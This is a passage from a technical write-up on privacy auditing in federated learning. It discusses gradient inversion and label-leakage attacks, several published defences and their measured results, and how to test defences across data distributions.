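The experiments showed the same pattern. On the breast cancer records, which have two classes, an attacker with examples of one class could name both groups, but without any labels could only guess which was which. On handwritten digits, the attacker's accuracy rose as its labels covered more classes. On the credit records, where the classes are very unequal in size, the defence failed even against an attacker without labelled examples, because the group sizes revealed which class was which.

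An auditor who tested renaming on balanced data against an attacker with no labels would have found that it worked. The same defence would fail against an attacker with one example per class, or on data where one class is much rarer. These tests varied which classes the auxiliary labels covered, but not what the examples looked like.

### Audits that clients run themselves

A client can audit its update better than the operator can, because it has its own examples and knows their labels. It can measure $h$ and $r$ on its own data and attack the update before sending it, so it needs no imitation. To be cautious, it should give the simulated attacker some labelled examples it held out from training, since a real attacker is unlikely to have anything closer to the private data.

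This still doesn't guarantee that the attack is as strong as a real one. A small client may have too few examples to hold any out, or to measure an accurate model's mistakes. If each client chooses its own noise level, that choice can reveal something about its data. The clients could avoid this by all using the highest level any of them needs, if they can find that level without revealing who needs it.

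Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, have clients simulate an attack on their own medical images. The shadow model is an image generator trained beforehand on a public dataset for a similar task. In each of the early rounds, the client does the following:

1. It trains its local model provisionally, to see what the update would reveal.
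2. It fine-tunes the generator to reproduce the private images from that update.
3. It compares the reconstructions with the originals and plans more noise for the areas that the generator reproduced well.
4. It reduces the noise in areas that matter most for the diagnosis.
5. It adds the noise to the images, trains again and sends the new update.

The generator also trains directly on the differences between its outputs and the original images, which a real attacker could not do. This makes the simulated attacker stronger than most real ones, and the private images help correct any mismatch with the public data.

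Jiang and colleagues tested the defence against two attacks. One uses an image generator, as their own simulated attacker does, and the other searches for an image directly. The table shows how the defence changed the reconstructions. A good defence raises the pixel error and lowers the structural similarity.

| Images | Attack | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Image generator | 0.035 → 0.102 | 0.49 → 0.29 |
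| Chest X-rays | Direct search | 0.021 → 0.021 | 0.53 → 0.38 |
| Retinal photographs | Image generator | 0.068 → 0.125 | 0.41 → 0.25 |
| Retinal photographs | Direct search | 0.064 → 0.088 | 0.41 → 0.28 |

The defence lowered the model's F1 score by only about one percentage point. It protected against both attacks as measured by structural similarity, but as measured by pixel error, it worked much better against the attack it imitated. On chest X-rays, it did not raise the direct search's pixel error at all.

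Protection was also relatively weak for a client with a single image, apparently because the generator overfitted to that image. When Jiang and colleagues tried the method on photographs of faces, it still protected the images, but the model's accuracy dropped sharply, whereas it had dropped only a little on medical images.

The defence would probably do little to hide labels. It adds noise to the images but doesn't change their labels, so the label counts in the gradient formula stay the same. The noise changes the model's average predictions, which could mislead an attacker who measures them on clean images, but an attacker who knew about the defence could add similar noise to its auxiliary images.

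FedLP, the defence that Wan and colleagues propose for federated distillation, uses the client's own model from the previous round as a stand-in for the attacker's copy. The client draws a random number $Z$ and tries adding it to the output score of each class in turn. It picks the class for which this would change the stand-in's training most:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_{x} \bigl\lVert G\bigl(p(x) + Z e_j\bigr) - G\bigl(p(x)\bigr) \bigr\rVert .$$

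Here $p(x)$ is the client's list of scores for public image $x$, $G$ is the gradient that the stand-in would compute from those scores, and $e_j$ is 1 for class $j$ and 0 for the others. The client then adds $Z$ to its scores for class $j^*$ on every public image and sends the result.

Wan and colleagues report that FedLP balances protection and accuracy better than ordinary noise. When the attacker's copy reached about 61% accuracy on house numbers, FedLP lowered the client's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points in the setting named for CIFAR-10 and by 11.9 in the one named for Tiny-ImageNet. The client's accuracy was about 59% in both settings, but clients that actually used unrelated images from those datasets reached only 51% to 54%, even without added noise. The defence tests therefore probably used house numbers as the public data in both settings, which would explain the similar results.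 If so, the results don't show whether the defence works equally well with different public data.

FedLP may also be easy to reverse. Because the client adds the same $Z$ to one class's score on every image, a copy trained on these scores would learn the client's model with one bias changed. A server that knew the method could try to estimate $Z$ in each round and subtract it. The copying attack in the tests doesn't include this step.

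Wan and colleagues also prove that FedLP's expected effect on the predictions, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is limited whatever public images the client uses. This limits the harm to training but does not guarantee privacy. They acknowledge that a larger change in the stand-in's gradient does not by itself determine how well the real attack works. The method targets model copying, and they did not test whether it hides label proportions.

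### What a failed attack proves

An audit gives only a lower bound on how much an update leaks. A successful attack proves that the update leaks at least as much as the attacker recovered, but a failed attack does not set an upper limit, because a different method or better data might reveal more.

Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, show how far such a bound can fall below the real risk. They train a model in the usual way, then show an attacker an example with either its training label or a substitute drawn from another model's predictions, with equal probability. The attacker guesses which label it is. They convert the attacker's success rate into a lower bound on the privacy budget $\epsilon$, where a higher value means more leakage. The table gives the range of bounds across several training methods designed to protect labels.

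| Formal privacy budget | Measured on CIFAR-10 | Measured on Criteo (advertisement clicks) |
|---|---|---|
| No formal protection | 2.1–2.5 | 1.3–1.6 |
| 10 for CIFAR-10, 8 for Criteo | 1.9–2.2 | 1.3–1.5 |
| 1 | 0.4–0.9 | 0.3–0.6 |

Without formal protection there is no limit on the leakage, yet the audit never measured more than about 2.5. Budgets of 8 and 10 gave almost the same result. An auditor who measured 2 could not tell whether the labels had a weak guarantee or none. One reason for the gap is that the attacker saw only the finished model's predictions, whereas a server in federated learning also sees gradients.

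Kalemaj and colleagues are unusual in allowing for distribution shift in their theory. If the substitute labels come from a poor model, they might, for example, include too many clicks. The attacker may then recognise them without learning anything from the model under audit, and the auditor would overestimate the leakage. To prevent this, the theorem includes a term $\tau$ for the largest difference between the true and substitute label distributions on any example. A larger $\tau$ lowers the leakage that the auditor can prove.

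The auditor usually doesn't know $\tau$, and Kalemaj and colleagues recommend setting it to zero if the substitutes come from the best available model. For Criteo, they trained that model on the previous day's data and assumed that the shift over one day was negligible. Mismatched data can therefore bias an audit, either by weakening the attack and hiding leakage or by helping the attacker win the game when there is no leakage.

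Client-level differential privacy, with noise that the clients add themselves, gives a privacy bound that holds whatever auxiliary data the attacker has. The operator can still use public data to estimate how much accuracy the model will lose at a given privacy budget. If the public data is misleading, the model may be less accurate than expected, but the privacy bound still holds. Encrypting whole updates also protects each client's update regardless of the attacker's auxiliary data.

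### How to test a defence across distributions

A suitable test would tune the defence on several distributions and attack each tuned version with auxiliary data from several distributions. The hospital example shows what the results might look like. The real hospital has a pneumonia share of 70%, and each cell gives the attacker's typical error, which should be at least 0.1:

| Data used to choose the noise | Attacker has public scans | Attacker has scans like the hospital's |
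|---|---|---|
| Public scans (noise of 0.008) | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Scans like the hospital's (noise of 0.030) | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The average error in the first row is about 0.16, which meets the target, but an attacker with good data gets within three points of the truth. The researchers should report the worst cell because a client can't choose which attacker it faces.

To test a defence, researchers could extend the CINIC-10 experiment suggested earlier. The auditor and the attacker would each use one of the two sources of images, with a balanced or a skewed label mix. That gives four distributions for tuning and four for the attack, or 16 combinations. Testing at both an early and a late stage of training would double this to 32 and show whether the defence weakens as the model improves.

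The researchers should fix the defence's strength before attacking the real clients, then let the attacker adapt to it. They should also report a guessing baseline and the shared model's accuracy in each cell, since a defence can always pass by making the model useless.

The worst result among the 32 cells will partly reflect bad luck, so repeating that cell with new clients would give a fairer estimate. Comparing that estimate with the results from cells in which the auditor, the attacker and the clients all use the same kind of data would show how much protection the defence loses when the distribution changes.
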